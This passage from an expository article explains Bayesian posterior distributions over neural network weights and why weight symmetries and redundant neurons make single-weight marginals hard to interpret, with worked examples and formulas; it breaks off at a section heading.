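# Interpreting posterior distributions over neural network weights

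## What a distribution over weights is and what it could explain

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training usually adjusts the weights until the network fits a set of examples, then keeps that one setting. Bayesian inference, the branch of statistics that expresses uncertainty as probability, treats the weights as unknown and assigns a probability distribution to all their possible settings. This distribution is called the prior before the examples are taken into account and the posterior afterwards. Most work on such posteriors is about how far to trust a network's predictions. A smaller and newer body of work uses them to study the trained network itself, which raises the question of which features of a posterior are informative about what the network computes.

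### A network as a function of its weights

Write w for the full list of weights and f(x; w) for the network's output on an input x. In the standard layered design, each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the results, and passes the output on. With w fixed, f is a function from inputs to outputs. Changing w usually changes that function. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, describes an architecture as a map from weight settings to functions and points out that the map is generally not one-to-one, because rescaling or permuting parts of a network can leave its function unchanged.

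Probability enters through the output. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a probabilistic model p(y | x, w), which assigns a probability to each possible answer y. For classification the outputs are the probabilities of the classes; for regression the output is the centre of a Gaussian (a bell curve). The likelihood of a dataset D of n examples is then the product of the probabilities that the network gives to the right answers:

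$$p(D \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w) = \exp(-n L_n(w)).$$

Here L_n(w) is the ordinary training loss, the average negative log-probability of the right answer, so a lower loss means a higher likelihood. It is cross-entropy in classification and, up to constants, squared error in regression.

### Prior, posterior and weight decay

Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with the prior p(w):

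$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

The denominator, which statisticians call the evidence or marginal likelihood, does not depend on w. It therefore cancels when one compares two settings w and w′:

$$\frac{p(w \mid D)}{p(w' \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid w)}{p(D \mid w')} \cdot \frac{p(w)}{p(w')}.$$

If w and w′ compute the same function, the first factor on the right equals 1 for every dataset, however large. Only the prior then separates them, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting a posterior.

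A distribution over continuous weights is described by a density, so any single setting of the weights has zero probability. Only regions can have positive probability, and a wide region of moderate density can have more than a tall, narrow peak. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) use this distinction to argue that most of the posterior's mass is on weights that generalise well, even if some of the densest points generalise badly.

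The usual prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule yields

$$-\log p(w \mid D) = n L_n(w) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_j w_j^2 + \text{const}.$$

The second term is weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. Ordinary training with weight decay is therefore a search for the weights with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) setting. A narrower prior means a stronger penalty. If the loss is an average over n examples, the weight decay coefficient is 1/(2σ²n), so a fixed prior has less influence as the dataset grows. Blundell and colleagues note that a Laplace prior similarly gives a penalty on the weights' absolute values.

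*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) extends the correspondence from the peak to the whole distribution for a network trained by gradient descent with added Gaussian noise. In the long run, the network's weights follow a posterior whose prior variance is T/γ, where T is the temperature (the strength of the noise) and γ is the weight-decay coefficient.

People choose a Gaussian prior mostly for convenience. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) finds no theoretical evidence that it is preferable to other choices. In *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes*, Krishnan, Subedar and Tickoo (2019) observe that it is hard in practice to hold prior beliefs about millions of parameters, so they centre the prior on the weights of an already trained network, which makes it a prior only in a loose sense. The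 online tutorial *Bayesian Neural Networks* gives an example of how the prior can be arbitrary. If the inputs are in centimetres instead of metres, the first-layer weights must be a hundred times smaller to compute the same function. A prior with one variance for all weights gives these smaller weights a different density, so the prior, and any interpretation based on the size of a weight, depends on an unstated choice of units.

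### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows these things at work is

$$f(x) = w_1 w_2 x.$$

It has one input, one hidden neuron and one output. The weight w₂ multiplies the input and w₁ multiplies the result, with no nonlinearity in between. This is the simplest two-layer case of a deep linear network, which is a chain of weight matrices. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) uses deep linear networks to test sampling methods. The tutorial uses a similar model, w₁ tanh(w₂x), which behaves almost identically when w₂x is small.

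Suppose the data are pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with Gaussian noise of variance s² on the yᵢ, and let both weights have the Gaussian prior with variance σ². Write S for the sum of the xᵢ², and m for the slope of the straight line through the origin that fits the data best. The squared errors then simplify, and the log posterior is exactly

$$\log p(w_1, w_2 \mid D) = -\frac{S}{2s^2}(w_1 w_2 - m)^2 - \frac{w_1^2 + w_2^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{const}.$$

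The first term measures the fit and depends on the weights only through their product. If m = 2, the settings (1, 2) and (4, ½) both produce the line y = 2x, so they fit the data equally well. The second term is the prior.

### From a posterior to predictions

The main conventional use of a posterior is the predictive distribution. To predict the answer y* for a new input x*, one averages the predictions of all weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior density:

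$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

In practice, researchers sample a finite number of weight settings from the posterior and average their predictions. Ordinary training is the limiting case in which one setting has all the probability. Wilson and Izmailov argue that averaging matters most when many settings fit the data, as is usual in modern networks, and those settings give different predictions on new inputs. Statisticians call this disagreement epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove, unlike noise in the data. Weight settings that compute the same function make the same predictions, so differences between their weights don't affect the average.

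### Tempered and localised posteriors

Many papers that speak of "the posterior" study a modified version of it. A tempered posterior multiplies the log-likelihood by a factor β, the inverse temperature:

$$p_\beta(w \mid D) \propto p(w) \exp(-n\beta L_n(w)).$$

At β = 1, the distribution is the ordinary posterior. Larger values concentrate it on low-loss weights, and smaller values bring it closer to the prior, which is all that remains at β = 0. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a theorem on measuring the geometry of the loss that requires β to be proportional to 1/log n, where n is the number of training examples. If β equals 1/log n, a million examples influence the distribution about as much as 72,000 would at β = 1.

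A second convention, which *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) follows, raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T. If the prior is Gaussian with variance σ², this changes its variance to Tσ². A "cold" posterior, with T below 1, is therefore a likelihood-tempered posterior with β = 1/T and a narrower prior.

The temperature became controversial in 2020, when *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* reported that the untempered posterior predicted worse than plain training and that lowering the temperature markedly improved an image classifier. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the same images. Arbel and colleagues still consider it not fully explained. When interpreting a posterior, the analyst chooses β, so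 a finding that holds at only one value of β needs a reason for that value.

A localised posterior goes further and confines the distribution to the surroundings of one trained network with weights w*. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives it in the form

$$p(w \mid w^*, \beta, \gamma) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^* \rVert^2\right),$$

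where γ is now the strength of the pull towards w*. The last term takes the place of the prior, but it expresses nothing anyone assumed before seeing data, because w* is itself the product of training. In the two-weight network with w* = (1, 2), it replaces the penalty on w₁² + w₂² by one on (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 2)². The result describes one network and the low-loss settings near it. An ordinary posterior describes every network that the data and the prior leave open.

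### How researchers approximate the posterior

Nobody can compute the integral in Bayes' rule for a network of useful size, so all practical work rests on approximations.

Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a long random walk through weight space, built so that the time it spends in each region approaches that region's posterior probability. Its best-known form for networks, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, uses gradients to make long moves, and needs the full dataset at every step. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is the cheap relative: it takes a gradient step on a small batch of examples and adds Gaussian noise of a matching size. For a localised posterior one step of size ε is

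$$\Delta w = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(-n\beta\, \nabla \hat{L}(w) - \gamma (w - w^*)\right) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\, \eta,$$

with the hat marking the loss on the batch and η standing for fresh standard Gaussian noise. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The Laplace approximation trains a network in the normal way and fits a Gaussian around the result, taking its width from the curvature of the log posterior there. Deep ensembles train several networks from different random starting points and average their predictions.

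Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble counts as Bayesian. Wilson and Izmailov consider it a good way to approximate the predictive average, whereas Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, accept it as a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. The two views are compatible because, as Wilson and Izmailov say, an accurate predictive distribution does not require faithful samples from the posterior. This is a problem for interpretation, since a method can predict well and still misrepresent the distribution over weights. For example, a variational fit that assumes independent weights will show no correlations between them, even if the true posterior has them. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) adds that reference runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo often differ substantially from approximations that take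 less compute.

Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the usual convergence guarantees for SGLD, a sampling method, fail for deep linear networks with two or more layers, because the gradient of the loss grows too fast far from the minima. The guarantees fail even for the network w₁w₂x, whose loss is a polynomial of degree four. In their experiments, SGLD still recovered known local properties of the posterior in networks of up to about 100 million weights, which theory does not yet explain. Sommer and Rügamer, who advocate sampling, maintain that it now takes about as much computation as the training that precedes it. The largest case in their survey is a Llama 3 language model, with 218 million of its eight billion weights sampled.

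Arbel and colleagues credit David MacKay with the first extensive study of these methods, in 1992, which used the Laplace approximation and found high uncertainty away from the training data. Radford Neal applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to neural networks in the same decade. His 1996 work showed that a network with one hidden layer and a suitably scaled random prior approaches a Gaussian process, a standard distribution over functions, as the layer grows infinitely wide. Both were mainly interested in prediction and model selection.

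### What a posterior might explain

Arbel and colleagues list interpretability among the attractions of the Bayesian approach, arguing that choosing a prior helps one analyse the task. Later in the same primer they concede that it is unclear what priors on a network's weights mean, which seems more important than the earlier claim. "Explain" can also refer to at least three different goals, and evidence of achieving one is easily mistaken for evidence of achieving another.

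A posterior can explain what a trained network has learned and how it turns inputs into outputs only if some feature of the posterior tracks the network's mechanism, meaning the internal steps of its computation. That feature should stay the same when the weights change but the computation does not, and it should differ between networks that work differently, even if their outputs agree. The interpretation also needs evidence from outside the posterior. If the feature singles out a component, such as an attention head (a unit of a language model that moves information between words), then disabling that component should have the effect the interpretation predicts. A correlation between a posterior statistic and a known structure is a start, but it doesn't show that the statistic could have found the structure if we hadn't already known about it.

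A different puzzle is why training yields this function and not another that fits the examples equally well. Let A and B be two sets of weight settings, each computing one of the rival functions, with the same likelihood throughout. The likelihood then cancels, and

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

When two functions fit the training data equally well, their relative probability is the same in the posterior as in the prior. A Bayesian account of generalisation therefore depends on how much prior probability each function has, and researchers must estimate this without first looking at which function did well on new data. They must also show that real training arrives at functions roughly as often as the posterior predicts. Ordinary gradient descent optimises the weights rather than sampling them from the posterior, and Arbel and colleagues describe research on the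 distribution of its solutions as still in its infancy. Even a successful account would not explain how a trained network computes its function, since A may contain networks that compute the same function in different ways.

The remaining ambition is to say how certain an explanation is. Let E be a claim about a network's workings that is either true or false of each weight setting. Its posterior probability is the share of the posterior on which it holds, and with samples w⁽¹⁾, …, w⁽ᴷ⁾ one can estimate it by counting:

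$$P(E \mid D) \approx \frac{1}{K}\,\#\{k : E \text{ holds for } w^{(k)}\}.$$

The formula is simple, but using it requires two conditions. First, E must have a definite meaning in every sampled network. "The fifth head copies the previous word" has no such meaning if another sampled network does the copying in its second head. Second, the sampling must be able to reach networks for which a rival explanation is true. Samples from a localised posterior seldom go far from w*, so they test whether an explanation survives small changes to one network, a narrower question than whether the data support it. Confidence in the predictions is not a substitute for confidence in an explanation. In the two-weight network, the settings (1, 2) and (4, ½) give the same output for every input, but the claim that w₂ is larger than w₁ is true at the first and false at the second.

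## Why the posterior of a single weight says little

The simplest way to interpret a posterior is to look at each weight's marginal, which is its distribution with all the other weights averaged out. A narrower marginal supposedly means that the data have determined the weight more precisely. The pattern of narrow and wide marginals would then show what the network has learned.

The tutorial *Bayesian Neural Networks* makes this claim about a small classifier with one hidden layer of five tanh neurons (tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1). The network takes a number from a sorted winning US Powerball ticket and predicts whether it was in first or third place, with 81% accuracy on held-out numbers. The tutorial calls a weight with a narrow marginal "decidedly certain" and describes it as less sensitive to variations in the input. The second claim is harder to defend, because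 the posterior depends on the whole dataset and does not change from one input to the next.

The claim about certainty does hold for some models. Suppose y = wx plus Gaussian noise of variance s², and let w have a Gaussian prior of variance σ². The posterior of w is then Gaussian, with variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(w \mid D) = \left(\frac{S}{s^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1},$$

where S is again the sum of the squared inputs. Every example with a nonzero x increases S, so the variance falls towards zero as data accumulate. The weight also has a plain meaning, the change in y when x rises by one. Here a narrow marginal really does mean that the data exclude other slopes. Statisticians call such a weight identifiable: different values of w give different functions, so enough data can single out one value. The weights of a neural network generally lack this property.

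### Changes to the weights that preserve the function

Consider a network with one hidden layer of M neurons and one output:

$$f(x) = b_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} v_i\, g(a_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Here aᵢ contains the weights into neuron i, bᵢ is its bias (a constant added to its input), vᵢ is its outgoing weight and g is the nonlinear function. A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves f(x) the same for every x.

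A permutation swaps two neurons together with all their weights. It only reorders the terms of the sum, so the output stays the same for any g. A sign flip reverses the signs of aᵢ, bᵢ and vᵢ. The output stays the same when g(−z) = −g(z), as with tanh, because the two minus signs cancel. A positive rescaling multiplies aᵢ and bᵢ by some c > 0 and divides vᵢ by c. The output stays the same for ReLU, the function that returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). This equality fails for negative c, because multiplying by a negative number changes which inputs ReLU sets to 0.

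Whether the posterior has the same symmetries depends on the prior. Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* that a Gaussian prior with one variance for all weights preserves the permutation and sign-flip symmetries. The prior's density depends only on the sum of the squared weights, and reordering the weights or flipping their signs does not change that sum. For any such transformation T, p(Tw | D) = p(w | D). In a tanh network, every weight into or out of a hidden neuron therefore has a marginal posterior that is symmetric about zero, so its posterior mean is exactly zero whatever the data.

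The density of a Gaussian prior changes under rescaling. Let A be the length of the vector of incoming weights and bias, and V the size of the outgoing weight. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by c and dividing the outgoing weight by c makes the neuron's contribution to the sum of squares c²A² + V²/c². This is smallest at c² = V/A, where the incoming vector and the outgoing weight have equal length. The prior therefore gives the balanced version of the neuron the highest density, but the unbalanced versions still have positive density and can together hold most of the probability.

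### The two-weight network worked through

The network f(x) = w₁w₂x shows what this does to marginals. Suppose the data follow y = x exactly. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, and a Gaussian prior gives them the same density. If the posterior consisted of these two points with probability ½ each, then

$$E[w_1] = E[w_2] = 0, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(w_1) = \operatorname{Var}(w_2) = 1, \qquad w_1 w_2 = 1 \text{ always}.$$

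The marginals leave the sign of each weight uncertain, even though the function is completely certain. They omit the correlation between the weights, which is 1, and a plot of a single weight cannot show this correlation. Someone who had only the two marginals and treated the weights as independent would give the lines y = x and y = −x equal probability.

The two points are only part of the solution set, since any pair with w₁w₂ = 1 fits equally well: (2, ½), (10, 0.1) and so on along both branches of a hyperbola. With unlimited precise data, the posterior concentrates on this curve, and the marginal of w₁ becomes

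$$p(w_1 \mid D) \propto \frac{1}{|w_1|} \exp\left(-\frac{w_1^2 + w_1^{-2}}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The exponential is the prior evaluated on the curve. The factor 1/|w₁| appears because the band of settings whose product is almost 1 becomes thinner, in the w₂ direction, as w₁ grows. The mean is zero by symmetry, and integration gives the variance as

$$\operatorname{Var}(w_1 \mid D) = \frac{K_1(1/\sigma^2)}{K_0(1/\sigma^2)},$$

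where K₀ and K₁ are modified Bessel functions, which are standard tabulated functions. For σ = 1 the variance is about 1.43, and for σ = 10 it is about 21.2. The data are the same in both cases and they fix the slope exactly, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

Comparing the posterior with the prior does not help either. Knowing the function perfectly makes the marginal wider than the prior at σ = 1, where the prior variance is 1, but narrower at σ = 10, where the prior variance is 100. With a flat prior the marginal would not exist, because the total mass along the curve is infinite.

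Approximation can also make the posterior of a single weight look narrow. Any continuous path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through settings whose product is zero, and these fit the data badly. A sampler that starts near (1, 1) will therefore tend to stay on the positive branch and draw only positive values of w₁, even though w₁ is negative on the other branch. A localised posterior centred on (1, 1) also stays there if the pull γ is strong. With abundant data, each weight then has a variance of about 1/(2γ), so the analyst's choice of γ determines its width.

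### How many copies there are, and when there are no others

M hidden neurons can be ordered in M! ways. With tanh, each neuron also has two possible signs, so a network with one hidden layer has 2ᴹM! equivalent weight settings, if no two of them coincide. That is 8 settings for two neurons and 3,840 for the five neurons of the lottery classifier. For 128 neurons, Wiese and colleagues give 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴. The counts multiply across layers, so a network with three hidden layers of 16 tanh neurons has about 2.58 × 10⁵⁴ equivalent settings. With ReLU the number is infinite, because the scaling factor c can be any positive number.

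These are lower bounds unless one can show that no other symmetries exist. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that permutations and sign flips are the only symmetries for a single hidden layer of tanh neurons, provided the network is minimal, meaning that no network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function. A minimal network has no neuron with an outgoing weight of zero, since the incoming weights of such a neuron could take any value. It has no neuron whose incoming weights are all zero, since the output bias could replace that neuron's constant output. It also has no pair of neurons whose total inputs are equal or opposite for every x, since one could shift outgoing weight from one to the other without changing the function.

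In 2021, Joachim Bona-Pellissier, François Bachoc and François Malgouyres gave conditions under which a deep ReLU network's function on a suitable region of inputs determines its weights up to permutation and positive rescaling. Any such conditions must exclude neurons that are off throughout the region, because small changes to their weights have no effect there, and neurons that are on throughout, because small changes to their biases can be offset by the biases in the next layer. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2024) mentions other work that has found less obvious symmetries in ReLU networks, so one cannot assume that the conditions hold.

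Both theorems assume full knowledge of the function, but a finite dataset gives only noisy values at some inputs. Minimality is also a strong assumption, because researchers usually train networks with more neurons than the task needs, and splitting a redundant neuron in two creates further equivalent weight settings.

### Identical marginals within a layer

Laurent and colleagues express the effect of symmetry as a statement about the whole posterior. Sort the neurons of every weight setting by some fixed rule, and let q be the resulting distribution over sorted networks. For permutations alone, the posterior of the original network is

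$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{\pi} q(\pi w),$$

where the sum runs over all M! reorderings π of the neurons. The posterior is therefore an equal mixture of copies of one underlying distribution. Their full result also integrates over rescalings, which do not have equal weights, because the prior distinguishes between them.

Corresponding weights of different neurons in a layer therefore have identical marginals. Swapping neurons 1 and 2 leaves the posterior unchanged but exchanges their weights from the third input, so those two weights must have the same distribution. In a weight matrix between two hidden layers, every weight has the same marginal because the neurons in both layers can be permuted. In the lottery classifier, the five weights that connect the number to the hidden layer must have the same marginal if the prior treats them alike. Any difference in width among their computed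 marginals would come from the approximation.

Laurent and colleagues estimate posteriors with large deep ensembles, though they concede that this is open to debate. The symmetry argument still holds, because if all neurons in a layer start from the same random distribution, nothing in ordinary training favors one position over another. In their smallest experiment, they trained 10,000 ReLU networks, each with two inputs and two hidden neurons, to separate two clouds of 200 points. A plot of the two output weights against each other showed a main cluster and its mirror image. Fixing the scale of each neuron reduced the scatter, and sorting the neurons removed the mirror image.

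They also compared the marginals of pairs of neurons in a network trained on data about the energy efficiency of buildings. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, showed no clear difference for four pairs, with p-values between 11.5% and 55.7%. After they gave the neurons a common scale and a fixed order, all four p-values were 0.0%. These results match what the theory predicts, although a high p-value cannot prove that two distributions are equal.

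In practice, samplers do not always reproduce the symmetry. Laurent and colleagues took 750 samples of ResNet-20, an image classifier, from the three Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains released with *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* For each sample, they noted which channel (the counterpart of a neuron in an image network) had the largest weight. By symmetry, this should be each channel equally often. A chi-squared test of this prediction on 750 independently trained networks gave p-values of 94.1% in an early layer and 2.3% in the last. For the Monte Carlo samples, both p-values were around 10⁻³⁰⁰.

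That number exaggerates the case, because the test assumes independent samples and successive samples of a chain are not independent. If each chain stays with one arrangement of neurons, the 750 samples contain only about three independent choices of arrangement. This need not harm the predictions, and Laurent and colleagues remark that it may even keep the sampler from wasting computation on copies. But it undermines the interpretation of single weights, because a chain can show a narrow marginal for one neuron and a wide one for another, although the two marginals are the same in the exact posterior.

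Weight decay does not remove the rescaling problem either. Laurent and colleagues trained OptuNet, a digit classifier with only 392 parameters, many times with weight decay, and calculated the smallest sum of squared weights that each network could reach by rescaling alone. This minimum is unique, yet none of the networks reached it. In one run, the average component of the gradient towards the minimum was 0.002, compared with an average gradient size of about 1.3, so training noise outweighed the effect of the penalty. The scale of a trained neuron's weights therefore depends partly on the particular training run.

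### Sorting, fixing norms and aligning

An obvious response is to keep one copy and discard the rest. Wiese and colleagues prove that one copy is enough to compute the predictive distribution for networks with finitely many symmetries. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019) adds that constraints of this kind can help chains explore the posterior.

Researchers have imposed such constraints in several ways. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) describes an early proposal by Pourzanjani and colleagues (2017) to sort the hidden biases and fix each ReLU neuron's weight vector to length one. *Numerical Generalized Randomized HMC processes for restricted domains* (2023) builds the constraints into the prior, using one set to rule out sign flips and another to rule out swaps. *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020) transforms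 the random numbers behind the prior so that interchangeable parameters always come out in order. Laurent and colleagues sort neurons by their first incoming weight because many modern layers have no biases.

Sorting works well only if the sorted quantity clearly separates the neurons. Suppose two neurons do different jobs and have average biases of 0.50 and 0.52, each with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation 0.1. Their order will be reversed in about 44% of samples. The label "neuron 1" will then refer to one job in some samples and to the other job in the rest, and its marginals will be mixtures of the two neurons' distributions.

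Sorting can also create differences between quantities that have the same distribution. If we draw two independent numbers from a standard Gaussian and call the smaller one "first", the first has a mean of about −0.56 and the second about +0.56, and each has a variance of about 0.68 instead of 1. The p-values of 0.0% that Laurent and colleagues found after sorting therefore confirm that sorting breaks the symmetry, but they are not evidence that the neurons have different roles.

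Fixing the norm is also partly a matter of convention. If we set w₂ = 1 in the two-weight network, w₁ equals the slope of the line. If we instead require w₁ and w₂ to be equal and positive, w₁ is the square root of the slope. For a slope of 100, w₁ is 100 under the first convention and 10 under the second. In both cases w₁ is identifiable and its value becomes certain as data accumulate, but the difference between the two values comes only from the convention.

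Wiese and colleagues use the samples to choose the arrangement. Their algorithm for tanh networks treats each hidden neuron as a point whose coordinates are its incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias. To remove sign flips, it looks for a plane through the origin that stays far from these points, then flips the signs of the neurons on one side so that all the points lie on the other. It then groups the neurons into clusters by comparing each one with its nearest neighbours across all the samples, never putting two neurons from the same network in the same cluster. Each neuron's cluster becomes its new label.

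Wiese and colleagues tried this on networks with three hidden neurons, which have 48 copies each. On one artificial dataset, a complicated marginal with several peaks separated into three marginals with one peak each. On another, three distinct peaks remained in the aligned posterior, and each corresponded to a different curve through the data. The second result is informative because it separates real alternatives from copies. However, they identified the alternatives by plotting the functions rather than examining the weights. The algorithm also looks for the arrangement with the fewest peaks, which partly explains why the picture is simple, and modern networks are much larger than the ones tested.

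Alignment can match whole distributions as well as single networks. According to *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Rossi and colleagues (2023) aligned the neurons of two independently fitted variational posteriors and could then interpolate between their parameters without making the approximation worse. This is good evidence that the two fits had found similar solutions with their neurons ordered differently, but it does not show what any of the matched neurons does.

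*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) lists work by Gelberg and colleagues (2024) that instead averages a model over a symmetry orbit, the set of all copies of one weight setting. If an approximation covers only one copy, averaging it over every permutation restores the others. It also makes the marginals of the neurons in a layer identical again, so the approximation becomes more faithful to the posterior but less informative about individual weights.

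### What an aligned weight means

After alignment, a marginal for "the weight from the third input to neuron 2" describes how that weight varies across matched neurons, instead of mixing every neuron in the layer. In a minimal tanh network with well-separated neurons, a narrow marginal also means that the data tightly constrain a property of the function, because by Sussmann's theorem the function determines the weights once the neurons' order and signs are fixed. This is the strongest defensible version of the tutorial's claim, and it requires minimality, a stable alignment and a sampler that has found all the functionally different solutions.

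Even then, a weight can be known precisely and still be unimportant, for example if it is almost exactly zero and the connection has almost no effect. A wide marginal can be equally misleading. In the linear model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, suppose the two inputs have the same variance and a correlation of 0.99. Both weights are identifiable, but with a weak prior each has about 50 times the variance it would have if the inputs were uncorrelated. Their sum is still known precisely, and predictions depend mainly on the sum as long as the inputs continue to move together.

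Neurons that alignment gives the same label may not share a mechanism. Two neurons with similar weights can have different effects if later layers use their outputs differently. A claim about what "neuron 2" does still needs evidence from intervention, and alignment only helps identify which neuron to disable in each sampled network.

The choice of alignment can also change conclusions about whole posteriors. Laurent and colleagues used a statistical distance called maximum mean discrepancy to measure how far several approximations lay from a reference set of 1,000 independently trained networks. For ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, on the TinyImageNet dataset, a Laplace approximation (0.0055) was closer to the reference set than dropout (0.0095), which samples networks by switching neurons off at random. After they removed the symmetries, dropout (0.0049) was closer than the Laplace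 approximation (0.0061).

The neurons of two large networks may not match exactly. Laurent and colleagues compared the predictions of 1,000 ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found no sign that any two had learned nearly the same function. Aligning such networks therefore means finding the best match between neurons of networks that compute different functions, so the width of a weight's marginal after alignment reflects the quality of the match as well as uncertainty about the weight.

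## Why more data does not remove the ambiguity in redundant networks

The theorems that tie a network's function to its weights assume a minimal network, one with no redundant neurons, but most trained networks have some. Two neurons can then split the contribution of one in any proportion without changing the network's output. More data can therefore make the function certain while the weights stay uncertain.

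### How a neuron splits

Take a ReLU network with p inputs, one hidden layer of M neurons, one output and no biases:

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\, \mathrm{ReLU}(a_m \cdot x).$$

Suppose the function needs a neuron with incoming weights a and outgoing weight v, and a second neuron is idle, with all its weights at zero. Choose a share c between 0 and 1. Multiply every weight of the first neuron by √c, and set the weights of the second to the original values times √(1 − c). A positive factor passes straight through ReLU, so the first neuron's contribution picks up √c twice, once from its incoming weights and once from its outgoing weight. Together the two copies contribute

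$$c\,v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a \cdot x) + (1-c)\,v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a \cdot x) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a \cdot x)$$

for every input x. The sum of squared weights stays the same too, because the copies have c and 1 − c of the original total. With one input, a = v = 1 and c = 0.36, the copies are (0.6, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.8). Their contributions are 0.36 and 0.64 of the original, and their squares add up to 2, as they did for the single neuron (1, 1).

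Splitting therefore changes neither the likelihood nor the density of a Gaussian prior. Weight decay favours one rescaled version of a neuron over the others, but no particular split.

The same construction works for k copies with shares c₁, …, c_k that sum to 1. If the function needs M* neurons and the network has M, each of the M neurons can be a copy of one needed neuron. Ten neurons can be assigned to five needed ones in 5,103,000 ways if each needed neuron has at least one copy, and every assignment leaves five shares free to vary continuously. Sorting the neurons can fix the order of the groups, but it does not determine the shares.

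### How the shares are distributed

Julius Kobialka and colleagues derive a distribution for the shares in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, uses it to calculate the means and covariances of the weights. For a fixed assignment of copies to needed neurons, and close to the split solutions just described, the shares within a group follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution. This is a standard distribution over non-negative numbers that sum to 1, with density

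$$p(c_1, \ldots, c_k) \propto \prod_{m=1}^{k} c_m^{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{p+1}{2}.$$

The shares of different groups are independent. Values of α above 1 favour even splits, and values below 1 favour splits in which one copy has most of the total.

With five inputs α is 3, and for two copies the distribution of one share is Beta(3, 3), with density 30c²(1 − c)². Its mean is 1/2 and its variance is

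$$\frac{3 \cdot 3}{(3+3)^2 (3+3+1)} = \frac{1}{28},$$

a standard deviation of about 0.19. A weight that equals 1 in the needed neuron equals √c in the copy, with a mean of about 0.69 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. The number of training examples does not appear anywhere in these formulas.

As the number of copies k grows, the typical size of each copy's weights falls as 1/√k, but each copy's share becomes less certain relative to its mean. The standard deviation of a share is 38% of its mean with two copies and 53% with eight, and it approaches 58% as k grows. Wider networks therefore do not have better-determined weights, even though the variance of each weight shrinks.

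The parameter (p+1)/2 comes from a volume calculation. Likelihood and prior density are both constant along the split solutions, so only the amount of space around each solution can make some shares more probable than others. The square roots of the shares form a vector of length 1. If all such vectors were equally probable, the shares would follow a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1/2, whose density includes a factor of c^(−1/2) for each share c. Kobialka and colleagues then add a factor for the space around each copy. A copy's p + 1 weights form a vector whose length is proportional to √c, so turning it through small angles covers a p-dimensional patch with size proportional to c^(p/2). Multiplying the two factors gives c^((p−1)/2), which has the exponent in the formula.

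This step has a gap because the weight is right for a neighbourhood of fixed angle, but both papers define the neighbourhood as all weight settings within a fixed distance of the solutions. As that distance shrinks, the volume per unit of surface becomes constant, so α = 1/2. In the worked example, Beta(3, 3) puts about 79% of the probability on shares between 1/4 and 3/4, whereas Beta(1/2, 1/2) puts a third there. The formula with (p+1)/2 therefore depends on an assumption about the surrounding volume and needs experimental support.

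The same formula also arises from the prior alone. If k neurons are drawn independently from the Gaussian prior, their shares of the total sum of squared weights follow exactly the Dirichlet distribution with α = (p+1)/2. If the shares in a posterior also follow this distribution, the data have provided no information about them.

### Whether data alone lead to the smallest weights

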